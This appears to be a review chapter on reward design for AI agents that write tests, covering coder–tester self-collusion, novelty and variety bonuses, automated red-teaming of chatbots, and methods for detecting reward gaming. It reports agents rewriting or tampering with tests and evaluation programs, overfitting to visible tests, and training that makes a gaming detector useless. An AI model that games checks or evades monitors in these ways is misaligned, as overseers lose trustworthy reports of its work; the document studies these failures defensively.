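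Pressure to keep suites small can still remove a valuable test. In the leap-year example, adding a test for 1900 to those for 2000 and 2024 catches no more mutants, so the shorter suite dominates the longer one and the extra test gets negative credit. Yet only the 1900 test exposes code that is missing the century exception.

There is no obvious fixed number of tests to aim for instead. Huang, Harman and colleagues studied 100 functions to find the point beyond which more tests brought little improvement. The median was three tests, but the number ranged from 1 to 14, and neither the length nor the complexity of a function predicted it.

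### Models that test their own code

When one model writes both programs and tests, it might make the tests easy so that its programs pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this self-collusion in *Code-A1*. They argue that it becomes a danger when the model can see the program it is testing, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests.

Their own reward formulas illustrate the argument. At the start of training, the coder earns the share of tests that its program passes, P. The tester earns half the share of its tests that are valid, V, plus half the share that the program fails. A model that received both rewards would get

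$$P + \frac{V}{2} + \frac{1-P}{2} = \frac{1 + V + P}{2}.$$

If all tests are valid, a model that writes both the code and the tests earns 1.5 for easy tests that the program always passes and 1.25 for harder tests that the program fails half the time. A separate tester earns 0.5 for the easy tests and 0.75 for the harder ones, so it has an incentive to write harder tests.

This assumes that training credits the tests with the reward for the code. That would happen if the model wrote a program and its tests in one answer and received a single score. But GRPO can also compare tests only with other tests, based on the tester's reward alone. Harder tests then score higher, even if one model writes both the code and the tests. Whether training rewards collusion therefore depends on how the designer assigns the rewards, and using two separate models is only one way to prevent it.

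Code-A1 trains the coder and the tester separately, starting from the same model, and shows the tester the program it is trying to break. It checks the tests against a reference solution. It keeps a *Mistake Book*, a record of tests that earlier programs failed, and removes a test once new programs pass it. After the first round, half of the coder's reward comes from these old tests, and the tester gets less reward if its new tests are easier than the old ones. Each of the tester's answers must contain a fixed number of tests, which rules out both single-test answers and padding.

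The comparison with a single model does not test the collusion argument, because Wang, Yan and colleagues hid the program from that model to prevent collusion. Nobody trained a single model that could see its own code, so the experiments do not show whether it would have colluded. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models were as follows, where the test score is the share of correct tests multiplied by the mutation score:

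| Training | Programs solved, per cent | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Coder only, with human-written tests | 56.2 | – |
| One model, tester cannot see the program | 55.9 | 6.8 |
| Two models, tester cannot see the program | 55.0 | 5.6 |
| Two models, tester sees the program | 57.0 | 7.1 |

The gain came from letting the tester see the program. Without that access, splitting the roles between two models did slightly worse than using one. With 7 billion parameters, the full method led the single model by only 0.3 percentage points.

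The researchers observed trivial tests when they rewarded the tester only for validity, and its test score fell from 7.1 to 3.9 when they rewarded it only for difficulty. The coder and the tester were separate models in both runs, so the trivial tests were ordinary vacuous checks rather than collusion.

### Removing the payoff from easy tests

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, train a single model to write both code and tests, but remove the incentive for the two roles to collude. Their method, CURE, needs some trusted tests for each problem but no reference program. The coder's reward depends only on the trusted tests, so the model can't raise it by writing easy tests. CURE also normalises the rewards for programs and tests separately.

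For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Programs that pass all the trusted tests count as correct. If a new test accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects even one correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct:

| Test | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Reward |
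|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 | +7 |
| Trivial, accepts everything | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Slightly too strict | 5 of 6 | 4 of 10 | −4 |
| Nonsensical, rejects everything | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Trivial and nonsensical tests earn nothing, but they score higher than a reasonable test with a small mistake. If a group contains no useful test, training could therefore push the model towards trivial or nonsensical ones. The problem is worse if none of the 16 programs is correct. With no correct programs to reject, a nonsensical test would earn the maximum of 16 unless training skips such problems.

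The reward comes from an analysis of how well tests separate a correct program from a wrong one. Let p be the probability that a test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes an incorrect one. The average lead that each test gives the correct program is

$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)b.$$

If a correct program outscores a wrong one by a positive average margin μ per test, the chance that the wrong program ranks at least as high after m tests shrinks roughly as e^{−μ²m/8}. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared their full reward with a simpler one that measured only soundness, giving 1 if a test accepted all correct programs and 0 otherwise. With the simpler reward, a wrong program had a 42.2% chance of passing a correct test (a) and a 14.7% chance of passing an incorrect one (b). With the full reward, these chances were 36.5% and 9.1%.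 If 80% of tests are correct in both cases, the full reward moderately reduces the number of tests needed to bring the exponential term down to 5%, from about 128 to 100.

Averaged over five benchmarks, CURE raised the share of correct tests by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved in one attempt by 5.3. When the model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, accuracy rose by 9.0 points. That gain would have been unlikely if the model had made its tests easier to suit its own programs, so there is no sign of collusion. But this is weak evidence about the danger of collusion, because the coder had nothing to gain from easy tests.

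A further experiment trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model using tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model instead of the trusted tests. The larger model improved about as much as it did with the trusted tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest extending CURE to train without labelled data. The coder's reward would then have to come from tests the model wrote itself, which would restore the incentive that CURE removed.

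## Experiments with bonuses for novelty, variety and speed

Mutation score and closeness to a collision are related to faults, but designers also reward testing agents for reaching somewhere new, producing tests unlike their earlier ones, or finishing quickly. These bonuses don't measure whether the agent is getting nearer to a fault. Designers hope that an agent that explores widely will come across faults, and that a separate check will detect them.

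### Two ways to reward novelty

The simplest novelty bonus counts visits. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used one at the games company Electronic Arts to test a map 500 metres square, with jumps, climbable walls and lifts. Their program keeps a list of visited points at least 5 metres apart. At each step the agent receives

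$$R = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{N}{500}\right),$$

where N is the number of visits so far to the nearest point on the list. A first visit earns about 0.5 and the five-hundredth earns nothing. An agent can collect reward by standing still, but only about 125 in total before the point is exhausted. All 320 agents share the same counts, so a crowded point runs out within a few steps.

The other common bonus uses prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction. It falls as a place becomes familiar, and computing it doesn't require deciding whether two images show the same state. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, agents without the bonus never found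 the goal, while agents with it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without using the game score as a reward. These agents still scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the screen was encoded. The researchers suggest this happened because game designers tend to put new sights where the player makes progress. Faults in a program aren't arranged that way, so this success may not carry over to testing.

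### Screens that nobody can predict

Suppose the toy ticket machine has an advertising panel that shows a random picture whenever someone presses a certain button. The network can never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus stays high and the tester can keep pressing the button until time runs out. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Even a perfect model of the machine would not solve it, because the best prediction of a random event still has some error.

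Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The researchers had not seen this problem in their ordinary games. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator stopped responding and cycled through random background colours. The agents triggered this failure by accident, but it would have been a useful find for someone testing the emulator.

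*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a more controlled test on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells had predictable contents, and the other half showed 200 new random binary digits on every visit. When the agent was rewarded for the network's prediction error, the network trained on its data had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells after 35,000 steps. Predicting one half for every digit would give an error of about 7.07, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about those cells. When the agent was rewarded for improvement in the network's predictions, the error was 2.94. Random digits earn little of this reward because the network never gets better at predicting them. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this remedy to work by Schmidhuber in 1991.

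Another remedy is to make the bonus potential-based. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes using the prediction error as the potential, so the tester earns a bonus when it turns to the panel, loses it when it turns away, and earns nothing more by staying.

Counting visits helps only if the pictures repeat, as when the panel alternates between ten of them and the bonus for each soon runs out. If the panel displays a new order number every time, a literal comparison of screens treats each one as a new state, and the bonus never runs out. Gordillo and colleagues avoided this by counting only positions on the map, but an app has no equally obvious measure of position.

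### Testers for apps and games

*Reinforcement Learning Based Curiosity-Driven Testing of Android Applications* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier agents that learned to test phone apps were rewarded for how much each action changed the screen. If two screens differed greatly, every switch between them earned a large reward, so the agents kept jumping back and forth, an example of the approach-and-retreat loop in working software.

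Their own tool, Q-testing, compares each new screen with a memory of earlier ones. The agent receives +500 if the screen is unlike all of them and −500 otherwise, so it now loses 500 each time it switches between two remembered screens. Untried actions start with an estimated value of 1,000, which encourages the agent to try them, as in Wiewiora's analysis of high initial Q-values.

Q-testing still has to determine which screens are alike. In a news app, every article has different text but mostly runs the same code, and Pan and colleagues warn that testers can waste a lot of time opening one item after another. Q-testing ignores text when it records a state, and if several items in a scrolling list lead to similar screens, it tests only the first. A neural network, trained on 6,058 labelled pairs of screens, predicts whether two screens belong to the same function, and it was right about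 90% of the time. Pan and colleagues do not measure how much time other testers lost to changing content. Skipping similar items may also cause Q-testing to miss a crash that only one article triggers.

They compared Q-testing with three other tools on 50 apps, for one hour per app, and counted crashes and exceptions as faults:

| Tool | Code coverage, per cent | Distinct faults | Actions per hour |
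|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey (random actions) | 43.5 | 109 | 53,000 |
| Sapienz (evolutionary search) | 40.5 | 62 | 29,570 |
| Stoat (builds a model of the app) | 38.8 | 130 | 1,804 |
| Q-testing | 46.6 | 197 | 1,693 |

Developers confirmed 22 of the faults that Q-testing found. Q-testing's coverage was only 3 percentage points higher than Monkey's, but it found 81% more faults. Stoat had the lowest coverage but found the second-most faults, so coverage explains little of the difference in faults found. Stoat and Q-testing both trigger system events, such as rotating the screen, and most of the faults that both tools found came from those events. The tools differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much the novelty bonus contributed.

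In the Electronic Arts experiment, the agents explored about 90% of the map in 24 hours, while random agents reached only the easily accessible areas. The researchers had planted some faults, and the agents' recorded paths revealed a missing piece of wall and every planted spot where a player would get stuck. The agents also found unplanted faults, including a gap between two objects where the physics engine threw the character into the sky.

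The bonus slightly discouraged agents from leaving the map, which was one of the faults the researchers were looking for. Leaving ended the episode, so the agent lost all the bonuses it could have collected afterwards. At 0.4 per step and the study's discount factor of 0.98, that loss could reach 20. Agents still escaped in several places during training, and the program recorded how.

Later work improved coverage by using several agents or a different search method. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, found that several cooperating agents covered more of a game than a single agent, on three measures and in less time. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* applies go-explore, the search used in the crosswalk experiments, to games. The method covered a game world 1.5 kilometres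 square within 10 hours on one machine, and did far better than reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus. It relied on the game's navigation mesh, a map of where characters are meant to walk. Gordillo and colleagues had avoided such meshes because players can often reach places outside them.

Exploration alone can miss faults that appear only after an agent completes a difficult task. In *Wuji*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) therefore trained agents both to win a game and to explore it. They first derived four oracles from 1,349 real bugs in four commercial games. Their agents then found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) puts more weight on winning. Its aim in the ice hockey game NHL 26 is to find varied ways of scoring that work too reliably, so the agents have to score often while behaving differently from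 one another. An agent that only visited every part of the rink would be unlikely to find these ways of scoring.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the exploring policy and the oracle need not be learned together. Keeping them separate limits the damage from reward gaming. A tester that fixates on an advertising panel wastes time, but this does not cause the oracle to report a fault.

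### Varied prompts for testing language models

Test-prompt generators find failures readily, but often the same one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot, using a classifier to detect them. Before training, 3.7% of half a million questions drew offensive replies. After reinforcement learning, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the generator had converged on a single pattern.

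The reward favours repeating the most successful question. Suppose one question succeeds 90% of the time and nineteen others succeed 80% of the time. Asking only the first brings the highest reward, although it reveals one weakness instead of twenty. The reward was also −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles this reward, so the generator gains a lot by refining a question that already works.

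Perez and colleagues limited the convergence with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the strongest penalty they tried, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid human testers had written. Weaker penalties gave more failures and less variety.

Some designers reward variety directly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested removing the reward for variety within each batch, and the generator collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts in both of the paper's experiments. One printed example just repeats the same two words.

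*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) compared each new prompt with all the earlier ones. One bonus was higher if the prompt shared fewer short word sequences with them, and another if its meaning was less similar, as measured by a model that turns sentences into vectors. An entropy bonus also rewarded randomness. The generator was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters.

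With all three terms, the prompts were more varied than with the plain reward and about as effective at producing toxic text continuations. Against models that follow instructions, they were both more varied and more effective. The entropy bonus alone helped only slightly, and sampling more randomly was not enough either. A generator that picks at random from ten very different prompts has high entropy but never tries new ones. The novelty bonus shrinks whenever the generator repeats itself, so the generator has to keep finding new prompts to earn the full bonus.

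The effect of a variety bonus depends on what it compares. Hong and colleagues also trained a generator with a bonus for variety in the target model's *replies*. It tended to repeat similar prompts that drew different replies, so it received the bonus without testing much that was new.

In the hardest test, against a Llama 2 chat model trained to avoid toxic replies, the generator found 196 successful prompts. In a small pilot study, 16 people wrote 100 prompts between them, and none succeeded. But some of the classifier's scores in the printed examples are doubtful. It gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a polite reply explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor. Some of the 196 may therefore be classifier errors, and a bonus for variety would encourage the generator to find many different errors.

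Rewarding dissimilar text has the same weakness as rewarding dissimilar trajectories in the driving tests, because a new wording can expose the same fault. The measure can also wear out. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing in meaning from earlier prompts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. A possible reason is averaging. Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts, and the generator finds one whose average similarity to them is 0.2, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. After 1,000 copies of that prompt, its average similarity to the whole history is still only

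$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.2 + 1{,}000 \times 1}{11{,}000} \approx 0.27,$$

so the copies continue to look new. Comparing each prompt with its nearest predecessor would expose the first copy immediately.

Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, build variety into the task. They first produce a varied list of goals, each with its own success criteria, and then train the generator on goals from that list. A prompt earns a goal's reward only if it meets that goal's criteria, so the generator cannot earn every reward with the same prompt. It could still approach every goal in the same way, because the list only ensures that the goals vary.

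### A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, tested speed bonuses on a 4-billion-parameter language model that looks for security weaknesses in isolated practice machines. A program checked whether each attempt succeeded, and the plain reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure. One bonus, given only to successful attempts, was 1 − H/20, where H is the number of rounds used (at most 20). A round is one call to the model and the actions it requests. Another bonus, of at most 0.1, depended on how much time the model and its tools took. Every version of the reward also included a small penalty for invalid tool calls.

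The researchers trained each version for 1,000 steps and evaluated it every 100 steps with 100 runs on machines it had not seen in training. They selected the best checkpoint for each reward:

| Reward | Step of best checkpoint | Success within 5 rounds, per cent | Success within 20 rounds, per cent | Within 20 rounds at step 1,000, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200 | 50 | 88 | 83 |
| Plus round bonus | 400 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
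| Plus time bonus | 300 | 67 | 90 | 87 |
| Plus both | 200 | 63 | 87 | 79 |

The four rewards gave nearly equal best results within 20 rounds, though the round bonus made the agent much faster. By step 1,000, every version had become worse on unseen machines while still doing well in training. The round bonus lowered the final result by 8 percentage points, whether added to the plain reward or to the time bonus.

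No failed attempt could earn more than a successful one, so the agent had nothing to gain by giving up early. Normann and colleagues suggest that the agent instead learned a shortcut from the round bonus, trying familiar methods before looking for evidence that they would work. Both versions with the round bonus often did this in their first round.

The arithmetic supports that explanation. Suppose an agent that examines the machine first succeeds in round 4 and earns a bonus of 0.80. An agent that guesses first earns 0.95 for succeeding in round 1 if the guess is right, and 0.75 for succeeding in round 5 if it is wrong. Guessing first earns more on average when more than 25% of guesses are right, which is more likely on familiar machines than on new ones. Under the plain reward, both approaches earn the same.

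The bonus also has more influence as the agent improves. Training compared eight attempts at each machine, much as GRPO does. If all eight succeed, the plain reward gives no signal, but the round bonus is still highest for the fastest attempt. At a 95% success rate in training, all eight would succeed about two thirds of the time, and in those groups the agent would learn almost entirely about speed.

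Normann and colleagues call their explanation only "a plausible reason", and they did not test it separately. With 100 runs per result, each 8-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, although chance is less likely because the difference appeared in both comparisons. The round bonus could also reach 0.95, more than nine times the time bonus's maximum. The researchers did not try other weights, and a round bonus of at most 0.1 might have done much less harm.

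## How designers detect gaming

Most research on detecting gaming concerns agents that write code and are rewarded for passing existing tests. Designers can use much the same checks for agents that write the tests, but the rates of gaming found in code-writing agents do not show how often test-generation agents game their rewards. Unless noted otherwise, the agents in the studies below wrote code.

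### What trivial policies earn

Before training, a designer can work out by hand what an agent would earn without doing any real testing. The table shows the results for three reward designs for the toy tester, with 50 steps per episode and no discounting. In all three designs, finding a fault earns 1, an invalid test subtracts 0.25, and running out of time has no penalty. Design A also subtracts 0.01 per step. Design B adds 0.05 each time the tester brings the ticket machine into a suspicious state. Design C does the same, but subtracts the 0.05 when the tester leaves that state or the episode ends.

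| Policy | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for 50 steps | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Submit an invalid test at once | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Approach the suspicious state and retreat, 25 times | −0.50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Trigger the same known fault in every episode, in 10 steps | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Search honestly for 50 steps with a 10% chance of success | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

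The last row represents an agent at the start of training that reaches the suspicious state once per episode. The table includes it because a trivial policy only has to outscore the policy the agent starts with. Design A favours an early exit, and design B favours the approach-and-retreat loop. Design C, which is potential-based, avoids both problems. However, all three designs give the same reward for a fault the agent has already found a thousand times as for a new one. To prevent this, the designer has to keep a record across episodes, for example to reward each fault only once.

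Running these policies through the actual reward program is also useful, because the program may not match the formula. Cursor's pipeline, for example, discarded broken tool calls, which the formula would not have shown. For a model that writes unit tests, the designer can submit an empty file, an `is not None` assertion, a copied example and a test with a nonsensical expected answer. If any of these earns more than a reasonable but imperfect attempt, the reward needs more work.

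Mutation testing can automate part of this. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied it to the programs that grade scientific tasks. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted the 780 results to the real graders. Of the 40 graders, 35 accepted no clearly wrong output. Four accepted outputs that were off by more than the task allowed, and one gave full marks to a table in which the main answers were missing. A language model's deliberate attempts to cheat had not exploited any of these five weaknesses, so such attacks and mutation seem to find different problems.

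### Attacking the environment before training

In an environment audit, designers ask a capable model to earn the reward without doing the task. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five public collections, in which an agent works at a computer's command line and a test suite checks the result. The researchers added an instruction to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task, and ran more than 40,000 trials with several models. A language model sorted the results, leaving 395 candidate tasks. Further trials and some checking by hand showed that 331 of the 1,860 tasks (about 18%) could be gamed. The rate ranged from 13% to 24% across the five collections.

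The published dataset contains 3,632 successful cases of gaming. In 2,243 of them, the agent's program passed every test but contained no real logic. Models given the same instruction to cheat differed in how often they did the task properly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38 of 2,163. The audit therefore shows what the environments permit, but not what an agent would learn in them.

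Repairing such tasks is harder than finding them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a companion paper, describes a loop in which one model attacks a task's tests and another repairs them. On KernelBench, a collection of programming tasks for graphics chips, the loop cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

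Rajan's main audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for their repair. An attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and usually the first 30 lines of the correct repair. It then proposed up to three changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Passing alone did not count as gaming. Rajan compared each successful change with the correct repair, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as gameable if some change passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct repair:

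| Attacking model | Gameable tasks, per cent | Gameable on an input that the bug report describes, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the repair | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the repair | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the repair | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The first version of the audit gave 28.6% instead of 22.4% because it counted the correct repair as an exploit on three tasks. The last row is probably the most relevant to training, since a learning agent does not normally see the answer. The right-hand column is a stricter measure, because a change that differs from the reference only on inputs nobody mentioned may be a valid alternative.

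Agents not told to cheat submit wrong repairs less often than these figures might suggest. Rajan ran the same comparison on 873 repairs that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding model. When run on an input from the bug report, 19.4% of the repairs gave a different answer from the correct repair. A language model reviewed these cases and classified 6.9% of all 873 repairs as wrong and the other differing repairs as harmless or unclear. In a newer dataset from Nvidia, the figure was 2.3%.

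In one part of the audit, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4, which had no special training for the task, to write tests that would block the exploits. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) were unsound because they failed on the correct repair. A second model judged whether the tests blocked the exploits, and running the tests showed that it was right in 31 of 61 cases. In one run, it reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. A designer who uses a language model to strengthen a test suite should therefore run each new test on a correct program and on the program the test is meant to catch.

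The same kind of audit would work for a test-generation agent. A strong model would try to write tests that earn the reward without exposing a real fault, and the designer would run those that succeed on several independent correct programs. If any of those programs fails a test, the model has probably earned the reward with an unsound test. The designer could also check the tests for inputs that the specification does not allow.

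Some tasks have the opposite fault, in that their tests reject good work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an agent that inspects each training task and judges whether its tests match its description. The agent identified good matches with 76% precision and 87% recall, so about a quarter of the tasks it approved on this point were poor matches. Poor tasks were much more common among those the coding model never solved. Likewise, when a test-generation agent earns no reward on a program, the cause may be a faulty reference solution rather than a hard search.

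### Comparing the reward with a measure outside it

During training, the reward is a poor indicator of gaming because it rises whether the agent is learning the task or a shortcut. The designer needs a second measure that never affects the reward. For a test generator, this could be a set of planted faults, preferably of different kinds from the training mutants, or real bugs like those used to check Ockhamareto's mutation score. If the reward keeps rising while the share of planted faults found stays level or falls, the agent is probably learning something other than fault finding. The set has to be large enough to show this. If the true detection rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 planted faults and 3.5 with 200.

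In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward rose with the probability that an evaluator, which was the same model, assigned to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, but when training continued much longer, it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and contained empty assurances that the answer had to be right. The collapse was not visible in the reward, but the researchers could detect it because they had the correct answers and could measure accuracy separately.

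Averaging the judgements of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The collapse largely disappeared when the evaluator saw the correct answer for 1% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable when it saw the answer for 10%. These experiments did not involve tests, but some test-generation agents, such as those that write test prompts, also depend on a model's judgement. For them, a small number of cases with known outcomes may help more than several additional judges.

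In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured gaming as the gap between results on visible and hidden tests. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model had to write short programs and could see one test for each. It earned 1 for passing that test, less a small deduction for long code, while the other tests stayed hidden. The researchers trained ten copies on this reward, with different random seeds, and another ten with an added penalty, replicating a method by Taufeeque and colleagues. They appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to the model's program. A simple classifier, called a *probe*, then estimated the probability of gaming from the model's internal state at that point. The penalty was ten times this estimate.

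A copy counted as gaming if the share of problems on which it passed the visible test exceeded the share on which it passed all tests by more than 30 percentage points. It counted as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems:

| Reward | Gaming | Collapsed | Neither | Problems with all tests passed, average per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible test only | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
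| With the penalty | 2 | 1 | 7 | 28.5 |

The seven gaming copies without the penalty earned high rewards by passing the visible test on 90% to 100% of problems, but each passed all tests on only one problem in 60. With the penalty, two copies gamed the reward, and one of them was barely over the threshold. With ten copies per group, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The improvement on hidden tests is more convincing, since eight of the ten copies with the penalty reached at least 23% and none without it exceeded 2%.

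A gap between visible and hidden test results does not always mean gaming. In *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, every problem had one verifier with a known weakness and one secure verifier. Many of the gaps between them came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker verifier had missed. Hidden tests can also miss gaming. Jiang and colleagues found 150 programs that took a shortcut and still passed them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with a language-model judge and a check for edited test files, and found that the judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added very little. A designer should therefore read a sample of the cases behind a gap before changing the reward.

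Counting attempts at gaming, including failed ones, also helps designers detect it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that tested their code. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but rarely gained reward by doing so. They then wrote honest solutions until about step 25, when they began rewriting the tests again, this time successfully. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds. A designer who saw gaming disappear at step 15 might have concluded that the models had unlearned it.

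Whether the models returned to gaming depended on how often honest work earned rewards. With easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other, which solved fewer, still went back to gaming. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, gaming came back sooner. In test generation, where honest rewards are often sparse, an agent that has tried a shortcut without success may likewise return to it if it still finds no faults.

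### Putting a detector into the reward

Designers can also subtract a detector's score from the reward. Jiang and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model and their own monitor, which reads the model's internal states while it writes code. They told the model that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected answers would count as success, so a high rate of gaming was to be expected. With the plain reward, 85% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were gamed. With a penalty of ten times the monitor's score, this fell to 1.5%, and the share of attempts that passed without gaming rose from 8% to 31%.

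The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the reward. In another version, some problems had a deliberately wrong test that no correct program could pass. The monitor detected the gaming, giving gamed solutions an average score of 0.88, but with a penalty weight of 0.5 they still earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56 on average, while a failed honest attempt earned slightly less than zero. The share of gamed solutions was 81%, about the same as without the penalty.

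A large penalty can do harm if the detector also flags honest work. An early version of the self-report probe gave honest solutions an average penalty of 1.99 late in the first 120 training steps, more than the reward of 1 for passing, so an empty answer scored better than an honest solution. Over ten seeds, the share of empty answers rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and only 2% of attempts passed honestly. The gaming rate was zero, so a designer who tracked only that rate would have missed the problem. A version of the probe trained on better labels did not cause this decline.

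Training can also make a detector useless. Jiang and colleagues tested a reward penalty based on the words in the finished program. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen gamed solution higher than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the agent's own solutions, the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and 46% of passing solutions later in training were gamed. The researchers' own monitor, which had no influence on this reward, still detected 96% of the gamed solutions. This is a good reason to keep at least one detector out of the reward.

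*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar success with a different kind of monitor. This monitor checks a coding agent's full record, including commands, opened files and network access, against a list of suspicious patterns. During training, the agent loses reward for a match, and a second agent regularly reviews new transcripts and adds to the list. Without the monitor, the share of tasks that passed their tests could keep rising while the share that passed without a match fell. Averaged over three benchmarks, the agent passed 60.5% of tasks without a match when the monitor was used and 40.2% when it wasn't. The share of tasks passed with a match was 0.6% with the monitor and 28.6% without it. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and these measurements, so any gaming its list missed would count as honest success.

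### Cheap warnings

Designers can spot some gaming without a separate detector, using statistics that the training program can easily record, such as episode length. Runtimes were longer when the simulated factory worker farmed emergency stops. Very short episodes can also be a warning, because an agent that has learned to give up ends them early. The share of invalid and empty tests, the number of tests per suite and the number of simulator errors are just as easy to track. In UTRL, the number of tests alone would have revealed that the tester had fallen back on two or three copied examples.

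Repeated failures of one kind are another sign. Suppose a tester finds 20 kinds of failure equally often, and later 78% of its failures are of one kind while the other 19 share the rest. The number of kinds is still 20, so counting them shows no change. A better statistic is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where p_i is the share of failures of kind i. It falls from 20 to about 1.6. The designer has to group failures by their cause for this to work, since small differences in wording or position would otherwise make copies look like new kinds.

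None of these statistics proves gaming. Adaptive stress testing is supposed to refine one failure repeatedly, and episodes may become longer because the agent has moved on to deeper faults. These statistics are most useful for choosing which episodes to inspect.

### Reviewing transcripts and finished tests

After training, a designer can read what the agent did as well as what it produced. For *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review looked for suspicious behaviour in transcripts from a Qwen coding model. The team had already made the environments harder to exploit by removing later changes from the project histories and blocking network access where the task did not need it. The table gives some of the results, in per cent:

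| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of these runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 60.0 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

Retrieving an existing solution was associated with a higher success rate in these environments, but overfitting to visible tests and tampering with them were not. The team concluded that protecting the environment is not enough without monitoring the agent's behaviour.

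Despite the negative associations, overfitting could still raise the chance of success on a given task, because agents may turn to shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, where they would have failed anyway. About 15% of all runs overfitted to visible tests and passed, or roughly a quarter of all passing runs. Because those runs earned reward, training would reinforce the overfitting in them even if it did not help them pass.

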